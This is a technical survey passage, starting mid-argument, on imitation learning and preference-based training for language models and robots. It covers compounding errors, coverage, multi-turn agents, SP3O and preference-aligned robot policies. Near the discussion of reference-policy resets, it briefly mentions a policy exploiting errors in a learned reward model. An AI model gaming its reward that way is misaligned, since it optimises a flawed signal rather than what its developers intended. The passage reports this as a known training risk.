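A low error rate is hard to achieve in the states the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger ("Dataset Aggregation"), runs the learner, has the expert label each state it reached with the action to take, adds these labels to the training data and trains the learner again. It outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Continued labelling in the 2017 robot and game experiments helped for a similar reason.

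### When the length of a text stops mattering

Language models have no expert to consult during pretraining. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that helps explain why the models can do without one. Training with the *log loss*, the usual loss for text, can in some situations remove the effect of the horizon entirely.

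The log loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The losses on all the tokens in an answer add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. Suppose the expert always gives the same answer to a prompt, and the model's total loss on it is 0.05. The model then reproduces the answer exactly with probability $e^{-0.05}$, or about 95 per cent. If answers are scored from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most 0.05 points below the expert's, however long the answer is.

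Both factors of $T$ have disappeared, but removing each one requires a condition. First, the possible reward must not grow with the length of the run, which holds if a bounded score arrives only at the end. Second, the total loss must not grow with length, which is plausible if one network chooses every token, because it then also learns more from longer examples. If the expert's answers vary, as people's do, the chance of an exact match is no longer the right measure, so the proof compares the probabilities of whole runs.

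The second condition can fail. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for a simple family of language models, the KL divergence between the training data and the model can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

### Why exact copying fails for continuous actions

A language model can choose exactly the token that a person chose, but a robot can't turn a joint by exactly the same angle. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a learner that sees $n$ noiseless examples of a smooth function. It can reduce its average error to about $1/n$ and still not match the function exactly on any new input. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then 1, and the bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ guarantees nothing. Rounding the angles to a fixed grid would make exact copying possible, but the rounding errors could compound.

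Their main theorem concerns a situation in which imitation should be easy. The expert and the dynamics are smooth and involve no chance. The learner sees $n$ complete runs by the expert, but it doesn't know the dynamics and can't try anything out. The system is also very stable. If two runs differ in their starting states or in their actions $u_k$ and $u'_k$, the gap between them satisfies

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

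with $\rho$ below 1. For $C=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, the effect of one wrong action shrinks to about a tenth within ten steps. This is true both when the machine runs without a controller and when the expert controls it.

The theorem applies to *simple* policies. A simple policy looks only at the current state, its average action changes smoothly with that state, and any randomness is the same in every state. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the size of error that a good learner can reach in the expert's own states after $n$ demonstrations. For any algorithm that produces simple policies, there is a system on which the error during a run of $T$ steps is at least

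$$c\,\min\big\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\big\}$$

where $c$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's actions can change with the state. The error therefore grows exponentially until it reaches a fixed size. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If $\varepsilon_n$ is $1/n$, cancelling it takes 131 or 17,000 times as many demonstrations. Other ways of using the same demonstrations don't help, even if the learner knows the cost function.

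This result is much stronger than the formula with $a$ and $e$, where the controller only adds errors. A real controller also reacts to the deviations that its errors cause, which changes $a$. If the machine has $a=0.8$ and the controller responds to a deviation $x$ by adding $0.4x$, the combined factor is 1.2. A slightly wrong controller can therefore make a stable machine unstable, and the demonstrations may not show which reactions are safe.

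### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has a state of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and two actions, $u$ and $v$. With the paper's adjustable parameter set to 0.4, the next values $x'$ and $y'$ are

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v$$
$$\text{System 2:}\quad x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=0.2y+v$$

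With no action, both return to zero. In system 1, $x$ alone would grow by 40 per cent a step, but a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, which then pulls $x$ back.

The expert for system 1 chooses $u=-1.4x-0.6y$ and $v=0.6x$. The expert for system 2 chooses $u=0.9x-0.6y$ and $v=0$. In both systems, $x$ goes to zero in one step and $y$ falls to a fifth of its value.

Now suppose the demonstrations start with $x=0$. Both experts then choose $u=-0.6y$ and $v=0$, and $x$ stays at zero, so the recordings from the two systems are identical. The learner can copy $u=-0.6y$ but has to guess how to react to $x$. If it chooses $u=-0.6y+ax$, then $y$ doesn't affect $x$, and each step multiplies $x$ by $1.4+a$ in system 1 or by $-0.9+a$ in system 2. These factors always differ by 2.3, so they can't both be between −1 and 1. The best compromise is $a=-0.25$, which gives 1.15 and −1.15, so a deviation grows about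 a thousandfold in fifty steps in either system. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't be copying the expert.

For the error to start growing, something must also move $x$ away from zero. In the full construction, half of the runs start in a different region, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only estimate. The learner's first action there leaves $x$ wrong by roughly $\varepsilon_n$.

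If the learner knew the dynamics, it could rule out every policy that makes the system unstable. But if the system is unstable without the expert, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no policy of any kind can always avoid exponential growth, by a factor of $2^T$. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 37 for a run of 50 steps.

### Chunks of actions and varied demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of the hard but stable kind and trained several controllers on it. A network trained by ordinary imitation to minimise squared error got better at predicting the expert's actions while its own runs got worse. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but the errors did not build up, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. This was partly because the task was to keep one coordinate at zero in a system that returns there by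 itself. The experiment confirms that the effect occurs in practice but does not show that it is common in real robots.

Two popular techniques from robotics did better than ordinary imitation. A *diffusion policy* produces an action by refining random noise in steps. *Action chunking* means choosing several actions at once and carrying them out without checking the state in between. Chunks of four or eight actions improved the diffusion policy further, and its error did not grow exponentially. This is probably because the controller can't react wrongly in the middle of a chunk, so the machine's own stability has time to reduce the deviation.

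A one-dimensional example shows why unusual randomness can also help. Suppose the next state is either $1.2x+u$ or $-1.2x+u$, and the learner doesn't know which. If it tosses a coin at each step to choose between $u=1.2x$ and $u=-1.2x$, it has an even chance of reaching exactly zero, where the system stays. The probability of not reaching zero within ten steps is about one in a thousand, but in that case $x$ would be more than 6,000 times its original size. The policy isn't simple, because the size of its random actions depends on the state. Diffusion policies can be random in this way, but the experiment doesn't show that this is why they did better. The learner could also alternate between the two actions, or work out the sign from the effect of its first action.

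Better data can remove the problem even for simple policies. In the two-system example, a demonstration that began slightly away from $x=0$ would show whether the expert reacts with $-1.4x$ or $0.9x$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert keeps the system stable and its states are spread out enough, the error of ordinary imitation grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. Adding noise to the expert's actions can sometimes produce such data.

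### From imitation to preference training

These theorems concern learning from demonstrations, not from comparisons, so they bear only indirectly on preference training. It is reasonable to infer that text has an advantage at the start, because a language model can imitate long stretches of human writing without the exponential growth of errors that is possible in machine control. But this doesn't show that the later preference training is easier for text.

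Reinforcement learning also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions because it runs the policy during training. A robot that drifts off course then receives low rewards and can learn to correct itself. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much this practice helps. Methods that use only recorded clips, such as contrastive preference learning, lack this advantage, but their recordings usually include bad runs as well as good ones, so they cover more states than an expert's demonstrations would.

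### Answers that the starting model almost never writes

A good starting policy also matters for exploration. Preference training can only raise the probability of behaviour that the policy sometimes produces, because nobody can compare answers that it never writes. Ibarz and colleagues encountered this limit in Montezuma's Revenge. The KL penalty also limits exploration, because the best policy under the penalty never writes an answer to which the reference policy assigns zero probability.

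Theorists call the probability that a model gives to good answers its *coverage*. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best answers}\mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average number of attempts needed to get a best answer, so a lower number means better coverage. If a model finds a best answer in one of two attempts for half the prompts and in one of 1,000 for the rest, the average is 501.

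Pretraining appears to provide good coverage. Instead of KL divergence, Chen and colleagues measure the share of texts from the data that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely. If a model makes one text in a hundred $e^{500}$ times too unlikely, that adds 5 nats to the KL divergence but only one percentage point to this share. They prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even where the KL divergence grows with the length of the text. In their experiments on a graph puzzle, the final KL divergence grew with the length of the solution, while coverage did not get worse.

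Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate the effect of poor coverage in a simplified language model where each prompt has one correct answer. If training must raise the model's probability of writing that answer from $\alpha$ to $1-\varepsilon$, the number of answers that need a reward is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon$. For a target of 95 per cent, this sum is 120 if $\alpha$ is one in a hundred and about a million if $\alpha$ is one in a million.

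A model that can only guess has a far smaller $\alpha$. If the answer is a string of 20 digits, a random guess is right once in $10^{20}$ attempts on average. If each token earned a reward, the model could find each digit in at most ten tries, or 200 in all. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simulations, answers with a starting probability near zero stayed near zero when only the complete answer earned a reward, but became more likely when each token did.

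The same limit appears in a real language model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers first trained models to make a certain quotation more or less likely, then rewarded them for producing it. Success depended strongly on how likely the quotation was at the start. Models that almost never produced it at first, including an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, learned nothing.

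These results are about rewards for correct answers, which give no information when every answer is wrong. Comparisons can still give information then, because a rater can prefer the less wrong of two answers, as raters did with the cars in Enduro. But this only helps if some of the policy's attempts are better than others.

### Losing good answers during training

Good coverage at the start can also disappear. Suppose a model writes three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, with probabilities of 0.17, 0.70 and 0.13, so its average reward is 0.80. If the model has one adjustable number per answer, the policy gradient changes each number by the answer's probability times its advantage. The change is 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034 for the best answer and 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the second-best. The second-best answer's number increases more because the model writes that answer more often. After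 one update with a step size of 1, the average reward rises to 0.82, but the probability of the best answer falls to 0.1685.

In this example the fall is small and soon reverses, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which it is much more severe. The model starts with at least a one-in-six chance of giving the best answer, and training with REINFORCE makes that answer exponentially rare before it recovers. Recovery takes exponentially many updates, because an answer that the model hardly ever writes has almost no effect on the gradient. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve sufficiently also lets the best answer become rare.

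Their remedy is to repeatedly reset the reference policy to the latest version of the policy. Each round then needs only a small improvement, so the penalty can be strong. In a simulation with a reset every 100 updates, coverage kept improving and the policy reached a high reward sooner. But the theory assumes that the reward is correct. When the reward comes from a model learned from comparisons, a fixed reference policy also limits how far the policy can exploit that model's errors, and repeated resets would weaken this protection.

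## Language agents with an environment, robots with pretraining (2024–2026)

In the theory so far, text has two advantages over machine control: simple dynamics and a pretrained starting policy. Both differences are now less clear. Language models hold long conversations and use tools, so part of what happens next is outside their control. Many robots start from a policy pretrained on demonstrations.

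### Replies that the model does not control

Suppose a language model helps an airline's customers. It asks for a booking number, and the customer may give it, give the wrong one or change the subject. If $x_h$ is the conversation before turn $h$ and $y_h$ is the model's response, the next state is

$$x_{h+1}=x_h;\,y_h;\,z_h,\qquad z_h\sim p(\cdot\mid x_h,y_h)$$

where $z_h$ is the customer's reply or the output of a tool. For a single answer there was no $z_h$, and every factor for the dynamics was 1. Now $p$ is unknown and partly random, as it is for a real robot.

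Two runs with the same opening response can therefore end very differently. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that this makes GRPO's comparison with the group average less stable than for single answers. It returns to PPO but treats each turn as one action, which lies between the token-level view and the bandit view. The value network then estimates value once per turn instead of once per token. Tool outputs can also be unlike anything in the pretraining data, and *RC-GRPO* (2026) cites work in which this made training unstable.

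A single reward at the end of a long exchange gives little guidance about which turn mattered. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) also rewarded useful turns when training a customer service agent with a simulated customer. Their first, simple rewards for each turn lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points. Designers of control tasks had the same trouble with reward shaping. Modecrua and colleagues fixed it by checking in recorded runs which turn-level events distinguished good runs from bad ones.

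### Comparing whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) have a judge compare two complete conversations that began with the same prompt, rather than two possible responses at each turn, as raters do for single answers. They argue that comparing turn by turn can give the model misleading feedback. As with the letter to the landlord, a rater can't tell whether a question is better than an immediate answer without seeing the rest of the conversation. Similarly, a seller's very high opening price may look like a mistake but can be a sensible first step in a negotiation.

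They also drop the assumption that every conversation has a score. Suppose three raters rank conversations A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, and the Bradley–Terry model fits it best by giving all three conversations the same score.

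Instead of the highest score, Shani and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers a conversation by $\pi$ to one by $\pi'$. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy. In the example, the equilibrium policy produces each conversation a third of the time. Against a rival that always produces A, it wins with probability (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2, and the same is true for B and C.

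The full objective includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy $\mu$, with weight $\alpha$, summed over the model's own turns. The penalty therefore limits the model's actions, and this kind of limit did not help in the insulin simulation.

To improve single turns, the algorithm needs to know how each response affects the final verdict. Shani and colleagues define the value of response $y_h$ as

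$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(x_{\text{end}}\succ\pi')-\alpha\sum_{h'\ge h}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_{h'}]\;\Big|\;x_h,y_h\Big]$$

Without the penalty, this is the chance that the conversation, once $\pi$ has finished it, beats a complete conversation by the rival $\pi'$. The rival starts from the original prompt rather than from $x_h$ because the best policy must also beat rivals whose conversations would never have reached $x_h$.

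Suppose a teaching program can either explain a topic or first ask what the student knows. Conversations that continue from the explanation win 45 per cent of the time, and those that continue from the question win 60 per cent. The algorithm, *multi-turn preference optimisation* (MTPO), makes the question more likely through mirror descent, which raises the expected value while penalising distance from the previous policy. If the two responses start out equally likely and the step size is 5, the question's probability rises to 68 per cent. The opponent is the model's current policy, so it improves as the model does. Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium when the program can store a separate value for every state and response.

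Their experiments used T5, a small language model by current standards, with a policy gradient version of the algorithm. In one experiment, a teacher guides a simulated student through a random topic, and the judge follows a written list of principles for effective learning. MTPO and a multi-turn version of RLHF with a reward model both did significantly better than methods that optimised one turn at a time, and MTPO did better than the multi-turn RLHF. In the other experiment, a car dealer tries to get a high price from a simulated buyer. MTPO learned only from comparisons but did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself. These results support judging whole conversations, but a real student may learn less from a lesson than the written principles suggest.

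### Finding the turn where two runs part

DPO can also be applied to conversations by summing the policy's log-ratios over all its turns in each run. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to train a model that plans tool calls, but notes that a single verdict on a long run gives only coarse guidance. DPO also requires deterministic dynamics, whereas a run may be preferred only because a search happened to return the right page first.

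Comparing two runs from the point where they begin to differ reduces the first problem. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, matched runs of a customer service agent by their states and collected 161 such pairs. Tang chose which pairs to keep using labels for whether each action was correct. The two sides of each pair share a history, much as Wilson's clips shared a starting state.

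The agent's average reward was 0.304 on 375 airline, retail and telecom tasks. Adding a graph of which tools usually follow one another raised it to 0.338, and adding DPO as well raised it to 0.355. Most of DPO's gain came from the airline and retail tasks. In about half of the telecom runs, the agent ran out of steps before taking any action, which left little for a preference method to improve. The gain from DPO is also small given that the study tried 16 DPO configurations and drew its training pairs from the benchmark itself.

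### Preference rewards beside automatic checks

A program can check some of what language models do, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one or by running code against tests. Researchers call rewards based on such checks *verifiable rewards*. No program can check in the same way whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite, so developers combine verifiable rewards with human preferences.

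Lambert describes two published training recipes in detail. In the fully open Tülu 3 recipe, developers first trained a language model on about a million examples of instructions and answers. They then trained it on about a million preference pairs, which made it much better at conversation and improved skills such as mathematics and coding. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on only about 10,000 prompts.

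Human preferences had been the main training signal for InstructGPT, but DeepSeek used them in R1 mostly to refine a model that had learned to reason from checked answers. DeepSeek first trained R1 on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards until its results stopped improving. Next it trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers, three quarters of them to reasoning problems. Preferences came in at the end, when reward models for general requests supplied part of the reward and automatic checks supplied the rest.

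In several recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialist models for different skills, then train one final model on its own answers to match the relevant specialist. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Developers of the leading commercial models have not published their full recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the training still depends on preferences.

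### One algorithm for robots and text

Few studies have tested the same preference method on both machines and text. Assmus and colleagues did this with SP3O (Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization). It builds on P3O, a 2024 method that compares whole answers to the same prompt. SP3O extends this to segments that can start anywhere in a run. It uses neither a reward model nor a value network, and it allows for random dynamics.

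The program runs the current policy, cuts the runs into segments of $L$ steps and pairs them at random. Under Assmus and colleagues' model of how people judge, each segment has a score

$$G(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

The second term corrects for what follows the segment, and $\hat Q$ is the judge's estimate of what the policy will earn from the last step onwards.

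Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=20$. One segment earns 12 and the judge expects 60 from its last step onwards, so it scores 12 + 0.826 × 60 = 61.6. The other earns 15 and the judge expects 50, so it scores 56.3. In most of the robot tests, Assmus and colleagues multiplied the difference between two scores by 0.1 before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the judge less certain. Here the difference shrinks from 5.3 to 0.53, and the judge prefers the first segment 63 per cent of the time.

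SP3O reverses this calculation. It asks about the same pair many times and turns the share of votes $\hat P$ into an estimated gap:

$$D=\ln\frac{\hat P}{1-\hat P}$$

If 32 of 50 answers favour the first segment, $D$ is 0.58, close to the true 0.53. One answer would not be enough, because the share would be 0 or 1, which gives an infinite gap.

At the first update on a new batch, before any clipping takes effect, the policy moves in the direction

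$$D\left(\sum_k\nabla\ln\pi(a^1_k\mid s^1_k)-\sum_k\nabla\ln\pi(a^2_k\mid s^2_k)\right)$$

so the actions in the better segment become more likely and those in the worse one less likely. RLOO with two answers per prompt has the same form. For later updates on the same batch, the program corrects for the change in the policy with probability ratios, which it clips as PPO does.

Comparing segments that start from different states does not bias the average update. A segment that begins with the robot upright usually beats one that begins with a fall, so its actions get credit they don't deserve. But any action the policy might have taken from that upright start would have received the same bonus, so over many pairs the bonus adds noise without favouring any action. Assmus and colleagues prove that the expected gradient from segments is the true policy gradient times $1-\gamma^L$, provided that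 the policy has not yet changed, the judge's estimate of the future is correct and earlier segments are more likely to enter the comparison. For $L=20$ the factor is 0.18, which affects only the step size.

### How long a segment should be

A short segment relies heavily on the judge's guess about the future. A long one depends less on this guess, but the judge can compare fewer segments in the same viewing time. If the judge watches $N$ steps in all and the guess is wrong by at most $\nu$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

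$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The table shows this limit for $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.05$ and an invented $\nu$ of 20.

| Segment length | Limit with 100,000 steps | Limit with 400,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| 50 | 16.5 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 11.3 | 7.0 |
| 300 | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 6.4 |

With more viewing time, the best segment length in the table rises from 200 to 300, because there is less noise and the judge's errors matter more. Assmus and colleagues tested this on Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner, with segments of 5 to 40 steps and six amounts of viewing time. Across 4,000 training runs for each setting, the best length rose with the viewing time, as the formula predicts.

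### Results on three simulated robots

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with P3O, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, and Zhang and Ying's method of comparing a policy with a slightly altered copy. Each policy started at random and received 100 updates. The table shows how the final reward per step changed as the runs got longer, averaged over 100 training runs per setting.

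| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O | Rose | Steady | Rose |
| Online DPO | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| P3O | Steady | Steady | Fell |
| Zhang and Ying | Fell | Fell | Fell |

At the longest horizon, SP3O did best on all three robots with at least one of its three segment lengths. The comparison slightly favours SP3O, since the other methods had no such choice of length. Clipping worked better than a KL penalty on Ant and Half-Cheetah and about as well on Swimmer, which fits the idea that a robot's random starting policy has little worth preserving.

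A program judged the segments from the true reward and gave 50 answers for every pair. Assmus and colleagues gave all methods except Zhang and Ying's the same total number of steps to compare, so methods with shorter segments needed many more answers. At each update, P3O compared 45 pairs of 1,000-step runs, while SP3O compared 900 pairs of 50-step segments. A full training run therefore takes 4.5 million answers with SP3O, compared with 225,000 with P3O. Even if one answer per pair were enough, SP3O would still need 90,000.

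The simulated judge also had an unusual advantage because it used the rewards that the robot went on to earn in the same run after a segment. A person watching a two-second clip would have to guess what came next. The experiments therefore show that the correction works when the judge has good information about what follows, but they don't test whether people could supply that information.

### Removing toxic sentences

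For text, Assmus and colleagues trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic continuations of prompts that tend to provoke insults. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. P3O and Online DPO compared the two whole continuations of each prompt. For SP3O, a program split the continuations into sentences and paired these at random, even across prompts. The Detoxify classifier scored each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the text with the lower score counted as preferred if the scores differed by at least 0.05.

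With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O achieved lower toxicity than Online DPO at the same KL divergence from the original model, but only matched P3O. Assmus and colleagues then trained on continuations of up to 128 and 256 tokens and tested all models on continuations of up to 64. With longer training texts, SP3O needed fewer steps to reduce toxicity, while Online DPO and P3O needed more. The relation between toxicity and KL divergence stayed much the same, so SP3O learned faster without improving its final trade-off.

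One would expect this if a single sentence spoils a long text, because comparing sentences identifies the insulting one. A longer continuation also gives SP3O more pairs, while the other methods still get only one pair per prompt.

Toxicity is an easy case for judging segments, however, because an insult is insulting whatever follows it. The text version of SP3O scored each sentence alone, without the correction for the future, and recorded only which sentence won, not by how much. The experiment therefore doesn't test the parts of SP3O that matter for a negotiation or a proof, where a sentence's value depends on what follows. And because the judge was a classifier, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed the same improvement.

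### Comparing folds of cloth

While language agents gained an environment to act in, roboticists built policies that, like language models, begin with pretraining. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Engineers pretrain it on many demonstrations and can then adjust it to particular preferences. GRAPE, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, gets these preferences from a vision-language model that judges separate steps of a task.

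DPO does not work directly on the diffusion policies that many robots use. These policies produce a movement by refining random noise, which makes the movement's probability hard to calculate. Researchers therefore use the policy's prediction error instead. They add noise to a recorded movement and measure how well the network identifies the noise. If the new policy has a lower error on a movement than the reference policy, it has become more likely to make that movement.

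Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.40 on a preferred movement and 0.30 on a rejected one. Training then lowers the first error by 0.10, to 0.30, and raises the second by 0.15, to 0.45. The training objective rewards the gap between these two changes, 0.25, just as DPO rewards a gap between log-ratios.

Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, tested preference alignment on two small robot arms that folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. Each garment had three possible folding sequences. The reference policy first learned one sequence from 100 demonstrations. To teach it a different target sequence, they used 60 demonstrations of the target as preferred examples and 60 of the third sequence as rejected ones. Nobody compared individual runs, so the data show which sequence the user wants but not which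 of two similar folds is better.

Besides DPO, they tested three variants. RPO compares each preferred example with many rejected ones and gives more weight to pairs with similar camera images. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each example, not pairs. Their own method, RKO, combines KTO's labels with RPO's weights. The table gives average scores over the three sequences, with ten attempts at each. A complete fold scores 1, and each correct pick or place earns part of that score.

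| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation of preferred examples only | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

RKO was the only method to beat plain imitation on all nine tasks. DPO, the method taken most directly from text generation, did no better than imitation on average. Scores varied widely between attempts. When Moletta and colleagues counted scores of at least 0.75 as successes, the probability that RKO was really better than imitation was 87 per cent for trousers and 70 per cent for sleeves. The evidence for RKO is therefore encouraging but not strong.

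Most failures began when an arm reached a position unlike any in the training data. Moletta and colleagues had collected some of their demonstrations by letting a partly trained policy control the arm until a person took over. Like DAgger, this method adds examples from states that the policy itself reaches, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Letting raters name the criteria

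In longer household tasks, it is harder to judge which of two runs is better overall. For example, a robot may serve toast with its metal fingers in one run, which is unhygienic, and use a spatula but drop the toast in another. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Torne, Mahajan and colleagues let raters compare two runs on several criteria, such as speed, hygiene and damage. The researchers chose the criteria for some tasks, but for the toast task the raters wrote their own, using 41 different labels.

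The reward model is a vision-language model that receives the images of a run and the name of a criterion. It scores every moment, and Torne and colleagues fit the sums of these scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, separately for each criterion. Unlike in 2017, each score depends on everything that has happened so far in the run, so the order of events can matter.

They trained π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, to imitate all the recorded runs, good and bad, with each run's scores written into its instruction. They chose this over PPO, which needs too many trial runs for a real robot. An instruction might ask the robot to fold shorts and add a score of 1.2 for speed and −0.5 for the third fold. After training, the user writes high scores into the instruction. Training by imitation also avoids calculating the probability of a continuous movement. The model plans 16 actions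 at a time and carries out eight before looking again.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a Franka robot arm, with 20 attempts per task. In the table, "successful runs" means imitating both the demonstrations and the policy's own successes. The method with a single overall verdict received about as many labels as the freeform method, except on the shorts task, where collecting that many was impractical.

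| Task | Pairs of runs | Imitation | Successful runs | Single verdict | Freeform |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Setting a table | 325 | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Serving toast | 295 | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The cube task exaggerates the freeform method's advantage, because only that method could specify which of three bowls the robot should choose. The others could do little better than guess. On the remaining tasks, the freeform method averaged 73 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for imitating successful runs. The gap is still large, though with 20 attempts per task, each success rate could easily be off by ten points.

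Raters made several judgements after watching each pair once, so each label took roughly half as long as an overall verdict. Their criteria changed as the robot improved, from whether it had folded the shorts at all to whether there were wrinkles or crooked edges. Knox and Stone had worried that rising standards would change the meaning of a key press, but recording the criterion with each label makes such a change visible.

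In a simulated task, the separate scores let the policy combine behaviours that never appeared together in the demonstrations, which showed a robot placing a nut quickly on a left peg and slowly on a right one. When instructed to place the nut quickly on the right peg, the robot took about a third less time than one using a policy trained on single verdicts.

Stating a preference in words is less reliable if the policy has not been trained to follow such instructions. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) told pretrained vision-language-action models, for example, to keep away from an object or to hold a mug by its handle. In simulation, the models followed these preferences poorly until they were trained on demonstrations of them. Even then, they had trouble applying a preference to new tasks or reconciling two conflicting preferences.
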